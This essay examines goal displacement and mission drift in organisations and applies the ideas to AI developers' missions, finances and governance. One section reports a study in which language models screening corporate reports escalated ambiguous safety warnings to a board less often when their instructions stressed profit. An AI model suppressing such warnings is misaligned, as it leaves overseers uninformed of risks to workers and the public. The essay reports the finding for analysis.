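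OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", but left it "up to the reader" to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI (The Next Web, 2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (news report quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

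*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that Brockman gave no definition, test or threshold when he said the "AGI era" had arrived. OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work, GDPval, comes fairly close to the Charter's criterion. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials left it out, though this does not mean that Astra did badly on it. One benchmark would not have settled the matter, and anyone who sets a pass mark also has to specify how to run the test. On ARC-AGI-3, which has AI agents explore unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

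One defence of Brockman's answer is that if progress is continuous, any threshold for AGI will be somewhat arbitrary, and it may be sensible to stop arguing about where to set it. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it no longer saw AGI as a single moment but as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and that August its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder reported. Euronews (2026) found much less emphasis on AGI in the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 than in the Charter.

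But the mission is still about AGI, and so is the most specific promise in the Charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It suggested that this might apply once such a project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise has lapsed if OpenAI has already built AGI, because no rival can then be first. Otherwise, its directors ought to be asking whether a rival is now that close. They cannot know which case applies until they define AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft had to attempt a definition when money under their contract depended on it, but they no longer face that pressure.

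### When a broad mission is defensible

Institutions can have good reasons to keep their missions broad. People can support the same broad purpose without first agreeing on how to divide the money, as in Perrow's hospital example. *Camping on Seesaws*, an essay on organisations that continually redesign themselves, recommends something similar in its aphorisms "Cooperation requires minimal consensus" and "Goals merit minimal faith". People who would quarrel over an exact statement of purpose can often agree on the next piece of work, and will find it easier to abandon a bad goal if they never had much faith in it.

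A broad mission also leaves room for what the founders could not foresee. Altman (2026) makes this argument for OpenAI in *Our principles*. He recalls that the company was nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model. He now considers the worry misplaced, but it led OpenAI to release models step by step so that society can adapt to each. He can also imagine periods when OpenAI will have to give users less power in order to make society more resilient. If the founders had fixed that balance in 2015, they would probably have fixed it badly. In return, Altman promises that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its operating principles change, and outsiders can check whether it keeps that promise.

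A broad mission does little harm if the institution also has a more exact rule to apply. OpenAI's safety framework has a "critical" level for models that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach this level. Such thresholds can be ambiguous too, but this one changed a decision, and staff could apply it without a theory of what benefits humanity.

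Altman's principles contain no such rule for the promise to spread the benefits. In them, Altman favours "universal prosperity" and opposes the concentration of power, but he does not name a result that would show OpenAI had failed at either. A director who wanted to object that a deal concentrated too much power would have no standard to cite.

The argument that a vague mission helps hold a coalition together fails when members have joined for incompatible reasons and some have already contributed. Someone who supported OpenAI in 2016 because it promised to share its work and someone who invested in 2024 hoping for uncapped profits could both endorse a mission to benefit all of humanity. They may not discover that they disagree until OpenAI has to choose between them, and by then the early supporter cannot take the support back.

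## Means that turn into ends

People who cannot tell whether they are getting closer to a goal can still tell whether they followed the procedure and whether their organisation is growing. They may start to treat the procedure or the organisation as the goal, a mistake called goal displacement. They usually do this in good faith, because the procedure or the organisation once served the original purpose and may still serve it most of the time. Sociologists have documented this mistake in government offices, a socialist party and a federal development agency.

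### Rules kept for their own sake

Merton's 1940 essay, collected in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), explains how officials come to treat rules as ends. An office that handles thousands of cases needs staff who apply its rules reliably. To ensure this, it teaches them to feel more strongly about the rules than the work requires, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than its expected load. The officials' loyalty then moves from the purpose of the rules to the rules themselves. They apply a rule even in cases its drafters did not foresee, and the office fails in those cases because of the same discipline that makes it efficient in general.

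Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that going to Antarctica had interrupted his residence, although he travelled on an American ship with an American expedition and stayed at a base on land the United States had some claim to. The bureau said it had no authority to decide whether the base was American soil.

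The case is less clear than Merton suggests. Equal treatment is one purpose of a residence rule, and an office that waived the rule for a famous pilot would have found it harder to refuse anyone else.

His account of the officials' motives is more useful. Pensions and promotion by seniority reward caution, but he warned against blaming self-interest alone, because officials also take pride in their craft, as even pickpockets do when they master a difficult pocket. He added that officials seldom fully realise what has gone wrong. An official may be able to recite the reason for a rule and still be unable to set the rule aside, so explaining the reason again will not help much.

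An AI developer's testers could also come to treat a procedure as an end in itself. Suppose a safety framework requires them to ask every model a fixed set of questions about biological weapons, and the questions become so easy that they no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Testers who are proud of running the set flawlessly may keep running it when they should be writing harder questions.

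### Leaders who protect the organisation

Robert Michels had already found a similar reversal among leaders. His 1911 book *Political Parties* dealt mainly with the German Social Democrats, because a party so committed to democracy was the hardest test for his theory. He reasoned that if a few leaders took control even there, they would do so anywhere, and he called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy.

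A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot settle everything in meetings, so it elects delegates and hires full-time officials. The officials learn how budgets and parliaments work, run the party's newspapers and hold its funds. Most members stay at home and are grateful to the officials. An official who used to be a metalworker would also lose his salary and social standing if he lost his post. A general strike might have provoked the state into dissolving the party and seizing its money, so the leaders grew cautious. They said they were protecting the movement that would one day bring about socialism.

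The party's leaders were partly right to protect the organisation, which makes this mistake hard to spot. The German state outlawed the party's organisations from 1878 to 1890, and a party that no longer existed could not have achieved anything. But if leaders cannot name anything for which they would risk the organisation, its survival has become their end. In August 1914 the party's members of parliament voted to fund the war, partly because they feared for the organisation, but also because they feared Russia and because of the mood of their voters. The vote is therefore consistent with Michels's theory but does not prove it.

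The best-known counterexample is the International Typographical Union, the North American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two parties had competed for its offices for decades, and members regularly voted incumbents out. Officers earned little more than skilled printers, so a defeated president could go back to the print shop without losing much. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time together in their own clubs, where they learned to organise without the leadership. Local branches were also strong enough to resist headquarters.

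Lipset and his colleagues did not expect many other unions to meet these conditions. Still, the case shows that Michels's law is a tendency that an institution can weaken, for instance by making it easier for leaders to leave office. The case is weaker evidence that an institution can keep to its stated end. Members who can replace their leaders can stop them from entrenching themselves, but a majority of members may want something other than that end.

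### Allies who reshape the purpose

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop one of the poorest regions in the United States. Its directors promised to work through local institutions instead of imposing plans from Washington, and called this the grass-roots policy. Philip Selznick examined the results in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949).

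For the farm programme, the local institutions were the state agricultural colleges and their advisory services, which had close ties to better-off farmers and their main lobby, the American Farm Bureau Federation. The authority needed political support because private power companies were fighting its electricity programme. The colleges and their allies provided that support and in return largely controlled the authority's farm work. Selznick called this arrangement co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence.

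That control changed what the authority did. Its agricultural staff came to represent the colleges' views inside it. They opposed other federal agencies that were trying to help poor and tenant farmers, and they helped defeat a policy of keeping a wide strip of land around the reservoirs publicly owned. Black farmers and their colleges got very little.

The bargain is defensible, since the authority may have saved its electricity programme by giving up part of a lesser one. If the directors had announced the trade and argued for it, it would have been a revision of the authority's stated ends. Instead they kept describing the policy as grass-roots democracy, although it gave a voice mainly to farmers who were already well organised. Selznick thought the doctrine was so vague that it helped hide the trade from the directors themselves. If he was right, their pursuit of a wrong end was not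 just deceit. Funders can reshape an institution's purpose in much the same way, and they usually have more leverage than a college.

### Work that nobody measures

An institution can also drift without any of its staff changing their minds. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The employee chooses how much effort to give each task, and t is the list of these amounts. This effort brings the employer a benefit B(t) and costs the employee C(t). The employer sees only noisy signals of the effort and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus on each signal, at rates α. The contract's combined value to both is B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα, where r is the employee's dislike of risk and Σ describes the noise in the signals. The employer picks the bonus rates that maximise this value, knowing that the employee will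 choose whatever effort leaves them best off.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that employees care how much total effort they make, but not how it is divided among tasks, so a higher bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. They show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure some of the work well. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be on any task that competes with it. Their main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests did not cover.

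A simplified variant, without risk or noise, shows how strong the effect can be. A team splits 10 hours between measured work, m, and unmeasured work, u. It earns a for each measured hour, and it values the unmeasured work at 6√u because it cares about that work for its own sake. The team therefore maximises a·m + 6√u. Moving a little time to unmeasured work loses a per hour in reward and gains 3/√u per hour in value, so the team keeps moving time until the two are equal, at u = 9/a².

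| Reward per measured hour (a) | Unmeasured hours (u) | Measured hours (m) | Value of unmeasured work (6√u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 6 |

The team values unmeasured work as much in the last row as in the first, but someone who saw only its timesheets would probably conclude that it had stopped caring about that work.

Suppose each measured hour is worth 1 to the institution, whatever reward it pays. The team's work is then worth 19 in total when the reward is 1, 16.75 when it is 2, and 15 when it is 3. With no reward, the team would spend all 10 hours on unmeasured work and produce about 18.97, so a fixed wage does almost as well as the ideal reward and much better than an excessive one. But managers who triple the reward from 1 to 3 see measured work rise from one hour to nine. If they believe the measured work represents all the work,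 they will think the institution is serving its end better than before.

At an AI laboratory, m could be benchmark scores or sales, and u could be looking for dangers that no test covers yet. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another, and paying strong bonuses only to the first. A laboratory could do this by having a separate safety team on fixed salaries. That would protect the team's time for safety work, although the people building the models might then treat safety as somebody else's job.

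### The argument for building at the frontier

Several AI companies justify building frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, as a means of making AI safer, partly on the grounds that safety research needs them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level and would be hard to study without such systems. It adds that some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. It also argues that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving this will require large models. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise reports that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models.

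The other part concerns influence. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's impact on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top" in which a careful developer shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

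Both companies acknowledge a drawback. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology without falling so far behind that its research suffered. Amodei now writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that leading also speeds up the field.

The research argument justifies access to frontier models more clearly than it justifies building and selling them. For years it was hard to get that access without building a model, because companies seldom let outsiders see how they trained theirs. That may be changing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, including to its training processes. If that works, some research that once required owning a frontier model no longer will. Outsiders would still depend on someone to build the model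 and could not decide how to train it.

Critics argue that staying at the frontier has become an end in itself for Anthropic. In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things the company had done in the past year. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), the list included $500 billion in computing deals, a secret chip-design team, and giving 26 percent of internal research and development to its model, Claude. Calvin argued that if OpenAI had done the same, Anthropic's employees would have called it proof of greed.

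The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to run both races. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also notes Amodei's concession in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If a company in second place can still set an example, he sees much less reason to accept the acceleration that comes with being first.

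In September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public the following month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that the company would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. Amodei has since proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company can consistently plan to do something while asking for a law that limits everyone, but its plan then depends on a process that its chief executive considers dangerous.

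Amodei answered Calvin by listing nine costly choices of his own, as 凤凰网 also reported. By February 2026, Anthropic had trained a model of its most advanced class, called Mythos. It shared the model only with a few partners, to strengthen cyber defences, and did not release it to the public until June, when its safeguards were ready. The four-month delay was long for a field where rankings can change within weeks.

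### What would count as evidence

The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for safety. It is weaker evidence that the company would give up its place at the frontier, because a company that holds back one model can go on training the next. To show that it still treats being at the frontier only as a means, a developer would have to slow its own training, or accept second place, when doing so served safety better. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unilaterally. On the evidence so far, the company seems willing to give up part of its lead for safety, but not all of it.

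A condition for leaving the frontier, written in advance, would be more persuasive than any list of past sacrifices. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he does not name a finding that would lead it to believe this. The 2023 statement is stricter in one respect. It warns that signs of the worst case may be "sudden and hard to spot", so the company should assume it might be in that case until it has sufficient evidence that it is not. If Anthropic published a list of results that would make it stop training, outsiders could check whether it acts on this assumption. OpenAI has promised in writing to give up the lead and assist a rival that is close to AGI, but the promise is unusable without a definition of AGI.

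Anthropic's treatment of the means has also changed. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In the same 2023 statement, it said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. By 2026 Amodei was counting the lead itself as an advantage for safety. Anthropic never promised in the earlier statement to stay behind, so this may be an honest response to a faster field. But displacement would look the same from outside, because Anthropic would come to want more of a means it once thought needed a limit.

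Any benefit from influence should show up in what rivals do. Anthropic published its safety framework before OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs, which fits the race to the top. But the British government was also asking developers for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and nobody can tell from the dates alone which pressure mattered more. Amodei's stories about recruits have the same weakness. To test them, a researcher would need to ask rivals' managers why they adopted a practice, and whether they would have copied it from a company in second or third place. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies joined Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown. This suggests that rivals' leaders listen to him, though they give up little by calling for a slowdown unless they also slow down.

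How a company uses its influence is also evidence. Anthropic had given congressional offices a draft federal AI bill, which leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and answers that congressional offices will treat such a draft as the company's request. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas. If Anthropic lobbies for that when doing so is against its own interests, the argument from influence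 will be stronger.

OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase, and that ratio would suit every developer as a measure. Neither kind of progress has an agreed unit, but companies could at least publish how much computing power and how many staff they give to each. If the share going to safety fell for years while a developer stayed at the frontier, it would be hard to keep calling its position there a means to safety.

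### Profit instructions in systems that screen warnings

Companies can now pass their operative ends on to software. Organisations use language models to read internal reports and pick out what managers need to see, and a model's standing instructions often mention the organisation's goals. In September 2026, *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how one sentence about such goals affects safety warnings. Eight language models from different companies each played a financial assistant reporting to the finance chief and board of an invented manufacturer of cleaning products.

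Each model read one report containing an ambiguous warning and an expert's plausible reassurance. In one report, workplace incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below a reporting threshold. In another, near-accidents had clustered on one shift, which a manager attributed to a good habit of reporting them. In the last, a chemical's eye-irritation score fell on the border between two warning categories.

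All the models received the same company policies, including one to tell the board about safety trends that could be early signs of a serious incident. Only one paragraph differed between groups, and the control group did not receive it. A second group was told that its primary objective was to maximise profitability, and that it should neither escalate routine matters nor miss material risks. A third group got the same objective with the costs of both errors spelled out. Each combination of model, report and instruction was run 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. Three language models, one of which was also among the eight tested, judged the answers by majority vote.

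The models recommended telling the board in 74.4 percent of trials without the profit instruction, 60.5 percent with it, and 66.0 percent when the instruction described the costs of both errors. With the instruction, the share of answers that accepted the expert's reassurance rose by 6.8 percentage points, or by 5.4 points in the version with costs. The models also rated the same risks as less severe.

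The models acknowledged the risks in their written reasoning in more than 99 percent of trials, but how they used the idea of profit differed between conditions. In the control group, 56.0 percent of the reasoning used profit to support escalation, for example by arguing that an investigation costs less than a lawsuit. Under the plain profit instruction, this fell to 46.1 percent, while reasoning that used profit to dismiss the concern rose from 24.2 to 36.1 percent. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, but the drop in warnings to the board does not depend on whether it does.

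The size of the shift varied widely around the average. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted the reassurance 20.7 points more often under the plain profit instruction, and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points. Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell to about 3 points when So set it to reason for longer. The average may not apply to other models, because only eight were tested. The result of one of So's five statistical checks, which allowed for the differences between models, also fell just short of the usual standard of significance. The models tested are older than the best ones in use by late 2026.

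A further 3,240 trials on four models left out the warning about needless escalation, to test whether it had caused the effect. A bare instruction to maximise profit still raised acceptance of the reassurance by 8.3 points, and one mentioning "sound business judgment" raised it by 7.2. Asking for both profit and safety raised it by 6.4 points, just short of statistical significance. An instruction about safety alone made almost no difference.

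According to So, this last result is evidence that the models were not simply following instructions. If they had been, an equally forceful instruction about safety should have moved them the other way. Another explanation is that the models already treat safety as a goal, so naming it adds little, while naming profit gives them a competing goal. Either way, the policy on telling the board stayed the same and the models applied it less often.

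This makes responsibility harder to assign than in the earlier example, where a vice-president knowingly left a warning out of a summary. The person who writes "maximize profitability" into a model's instructions may not intend to hide anything, and the board sees only that fewer warnings arrive, which looks like good news.

The effect disappeared for obvious dangers, such as an immediate fire hazard, which every model escalated whatever its instructions. Each trial used one short document, whereas a real system might have hundreds in its context. A company can test its own system by running the same reports with and without the sentence about profit. Repeating So's main experiment would cost about $123.

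## Dependence on money and owners

The Tennessee Valley Authority gave up much of its farm programme because it needed allies. Most organisations need money more than allies, and the people who supply it can change an organisation's purpose in the same way. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out a general theory of this, known as resource dependence, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that whoever supplies something an organisation cannot do without gains a say in what it does, and that managers will change its goals if the organisation needs this to survive.

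A supplier's influence over an organisation depends on how badly the organisation needs the resource, how freely the supplier can withhold it, and whether the organisation could get it elsewhere. A charity that gets 80 percent of its income from one foundation will find it hard to refuse that foundation's suggestions. If the same money came from 500 unconnected donors, the charity could ignore any one of them. Managers can reduce their organisation's dependence by finding new suppliers, merging with existing ones or lobbying for laws that secure the supply. Some co-opt an important supplier by giving it a seat on the board.

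### From new clients to a new purpose

Funders are more likely to favour some of an organisation's clients over others than to ask it to give up its mission, which they rarely do. *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014) cites 1966 research by Robert Scott, who found that programmes for the blind had shifted towards "employable" adults because donors found them more appealing. The managers could still truthfully say that they were serving the blind, because everyone in the programmes was blind.

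New clients need different staff. An agency that finds jobs for blind adults will hire employment advisers and need fewer people who know how to help a blind 80-year-old live at home. It will also hire people who can write grant applications and report to funders. These employees are likely to gain power, as the administrators did in Perrow's hospitals.

The new managers then choose the next programmes from what they know how to do. Someone who joins ten years later may sincerely believe that the agency exists to get blind people into work. By then it is pursuing a wrong end, although nobody had to betray the original one. But some people do notice the change. In a 1998 survey that Koch and colleagues also cite, nearly a quarter of respondents admitted changing priorities or goals to get a particular contribution.

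### Small loans and commercial investors

Researchers have measured this kind of drift most thoroughly in microfinance. Many lenders began as charities and later took money from commercial investors. Assessing and collecting a $100 loan costs almost as much as a $1,000 one, so a lender that must make a profit has a reason to look for richer borrowers. Lenders publish their average loan size, a rough sign of how poor their borrowers are.

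In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm studied 379 lenders in 74 countries over 11 years, using reports from specialist rating agencies. Their main measure of drift was average loan size. They also checked whether lenders were moving from group loans to individual ones, from rural to urban customers, and away from women. Across the industry, they found no increase in average loan size and no shift towards individual loans or urban customers. But a lender's loans tended to get larger when its average profit or average costs rose. They concluded that a lender could best protect its mission by becoming more efficient.

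The sample probably overrepresents lenders that wanted outside money, because lenders often get rated to attract funders. A lender that had moved to richer clients before its first rating would not have shown up as drifting.

Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch compared microfinance lenders in two papers. *Financial Performance and Outreach* (2007) covered 124 institutions in 49 countries and found that lenders could make a profit while serving the poor, but that there was a trade-off between profit and serving the very poorest. Larger lenders also tended to make larger loans and lend less to women. *Microfinance Meets the Market* (2009) covered 346 institutions and found that microfinance banks made much larger loans than nonprofit lenders did. Neither comparison shows that any lender changed, because a bank that makes larger loans to shopkeepers may have been founded to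 do so.

Even if a lender's average loan grows, the lender has not necessarily drifted from its mission. Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz gave two other explanations in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2011). Lenders often start a new borrower with a small loan and offer larger ones as the borrower repays, so the average loan can grow while the clients stay the same. A lender can also take on better-off clients and use the profit to serve more poor ones, a practice economists call cross-subsidy.

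Suppose a lender has a yearly grant of $10,000. It loses $20 on each $100 loan to a poor borrower and earns $30 on each $1,000 loan to a better-off one.

| Lender's policy | Poor borrowers | Better-off borrowers | Average loan | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lends only to the poor | 500 | 0 | $100 | $0 |
| Spends all profit on poor borrowers | 800 | 200 | $280 | $0 |
| Keeps some of the money | 400 | 100 | $280 | $5,000 |

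The average loan is $280 under both of the last two policies, but compared with lending only to the poor, one policy reaches 300 more poor borrowers and the other reaches 100 fewer. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the number of poor borrowers and the use of the surplus, but few lenders reported either in a comparable form. Armendáriz and Szafarz also showed that the best mix of clients depends on the local population and on how much more it costs to serve the poor, so the same increase in loan size may mean different things in Latin America and South Asia.

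Loan size also doesn't measure what borrowers are charged. Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a nonprofit, sold shares to the public in 2007 while charging poor borrowers close to 100 percent interest a year, including tax. It had kept its clients, but critics thought it had changed what it was doing for them.

Later research has reached mixed conclusions. In a 2018 meta-analysis of trade-offs between financial and social performance in microfinance, Patrick Reichert found that the results depended partly on how researchers measured each. Studies of lenders' costs were more likely to find a trade-off than studies of their profits. This makes sense because small loans are expensive to make, but lenders can cover the expense in several ways. Microfinance lenders do face real pressure, but many seem to have resisted it.

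### Missions that did not follow the money

Koch and colleagues tested the theory on nonprofits' mission statements. Starting in 1980 with a sample of charities around Minneapolis and St Paul, they interviewed executives repeatedly over about 15 years. By the end, 155 organisations were left with usable statements. The researchers recorded which of nine activities and 13 groups of beneficiaries each statement mentioned, then tried to predict which it would mention four years later, allowing for those it already mentioned.

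Koch and colleagues concluded that, at least in their sample, "mission did not follow money". Neither the share of an organisation's income from government nor its reliance on donations and volunteers was a significant predictor overall, but the missions of its partners were. Partners were other nonprofits in the sample with which the organisation exchanged information, staff or clients, or where its managers knew someone personally. If all of an organisation's partners listed an activity, its odds of listing that activity four years later were about 13 times those of a similar organisation with no such partners.

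This result counts seriously against a simple version of resource dependence, but the test has gaps. It measured the kind of money an organisation received, not whether a single funder could close it down, so a charity with one dominant donor could have had the same score as one with 500 small donors. It would have missed changes made and reversed within four years, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, and changes in charities that closed. Mission statements are also official goals, which Perrow had found to change much later than policy, although in these charities, at least, the statements matched what managers said their organisations were doing.

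The influence of partners is harder to explain. They may pass on news of unmet needs or new grants, or people who work together may come to value the same things. The researchers found no sign that organisations copied their partners more when their own funding was uncertain. AI developers hire from one another and answer to many of the same investors and officials, so a similar influence may help explain why their missions sound alike.

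Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) studied the effects of a complete change of owner by comparing 237 American hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 points at the others. The researchers found no significant difference in how death rates or the quality of care changed among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The converted hospitals also did not start treating a smaller share of poor, Black or Hispanic patients.

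On this evidence, new owners who want a profit do not necessarily change whom an organisation serves. But the measures provide little information about uninsured patients, whom a for-profit hospital has the most reason to avoid. Many American nonprofit hospitals were also already behaving much like businesses. If a hospital's operative end was financial before the sale, the conversion only changed its stated end to match.

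### What AI developers owe

AI developers need far more money than any charity or hospital. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). For the sale, it had to file a registration statement with the American securities regulator in October and amend it in November. These documents are better evidence of its finances than its publicity, because investors can sue over false statements in them.

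The amended filing showed third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term contracts for computing power and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Revenue was still growing very fast, though more slowly than before, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

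Anthropic's spending commitments are better evidence of its dependence than one quarter's loss. They came to $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the October filing had already disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The payments fall due over many years, during which Anthropic expects to grow much larger. But if it stopped releasing models for a year because it thought they were unsafe, it would still owe whatever it could not cancel. Keeping a promise to stop if necessary would therefore cost the company more now than when it was small.

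Anthropic is not short of cash for now. Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. But that cash and the proceeds of the share sale would together cover less than a quarter of its commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or future investors, so Anthropic will have to keep them willing to provide it.

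OpenAI is in a similar position. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company had told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Its revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. In November 2025, Altman had put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The two totals cover different periods and may not count the same things, so the difference between them is not a measure of how much OpenAI cut its plans. OpenAI could not pay either amount without enormous growth.

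Computing power also meets Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions unusually well. Frontier developers cannot do without it, and only a few companies can supply it at the scale they need. Amazon and Google both sell it to Anthropic and own part of the company, and Google also competes directly with it. Anthropic reduces the risk by buying from several suppliers. Nathan Calvin counted Anthropic's secret chip-design team among the signs that the company had changed, but designing its own chips would also make it less dependent on companies that might want to change it.

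### Anthropic's defences against its owners

Anthropic has tried to take money from investors without giving them control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026) describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". It combines public benefit corporation status, an independent trust that chooses some of the directors, and a single share that gives the founders a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters.

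#### Benefit-corporation status

Public benefit status protects directors who want to put the mission ahead of profit. In an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, he offered so much money that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

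This defence mainly addresses directors who knowingly deviate from the mission, because they can no longer claim that the law forced them to. It does much less about directors who are mistaken about what the mission requires. Courts generally defer to a board's judgment on how to balance its duties, as Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg note in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people inside the Silicon Valley bubble "really think" their work is for the good of humanity and might not ask the right questions about how to measure it.

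Since the share sale, more shareholders have been able to sue over the balancing duty. For a listed company, Delaware requires the shareholders who sue to hold at least $2 million of stock together, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's value. They could sue to defend the public benefit, but they may be at least as likely to complain that the company is giving up too much profit.

Since 2020, Delaware has also let a company drop the status with the approval of its board and a majority of the voting stock, unless its charter sets a higher bar. The founders' votes would be very hard to overcome, whether they wanted to keep the status or drop it.

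#### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders have these votes through a single Class F share, which is held by a company they own. The share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and ordinary shareholders split the rest. Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' vote by issuing more stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders could give away 98 percent of their own stock and keep this control. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock.

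The founders' voting power is a strong defence against the drift that microfinance researchers looked for, in which new investors push an organisation towards a wrong end. A hedge fund that wanted fewer safety tests and more sales could buy every share on the market and still lose the vote. Anthropic trusts the founders with this power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (from the filing, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

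The defence fails if the founders themselves drift, and they too have money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth between $16.8 billion and $18.7 billion at the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. That weakens the financial motive considerably, but each would still have more than $3 billion. Michels would have worried more about leaders whom nobody can vote out than about the money.

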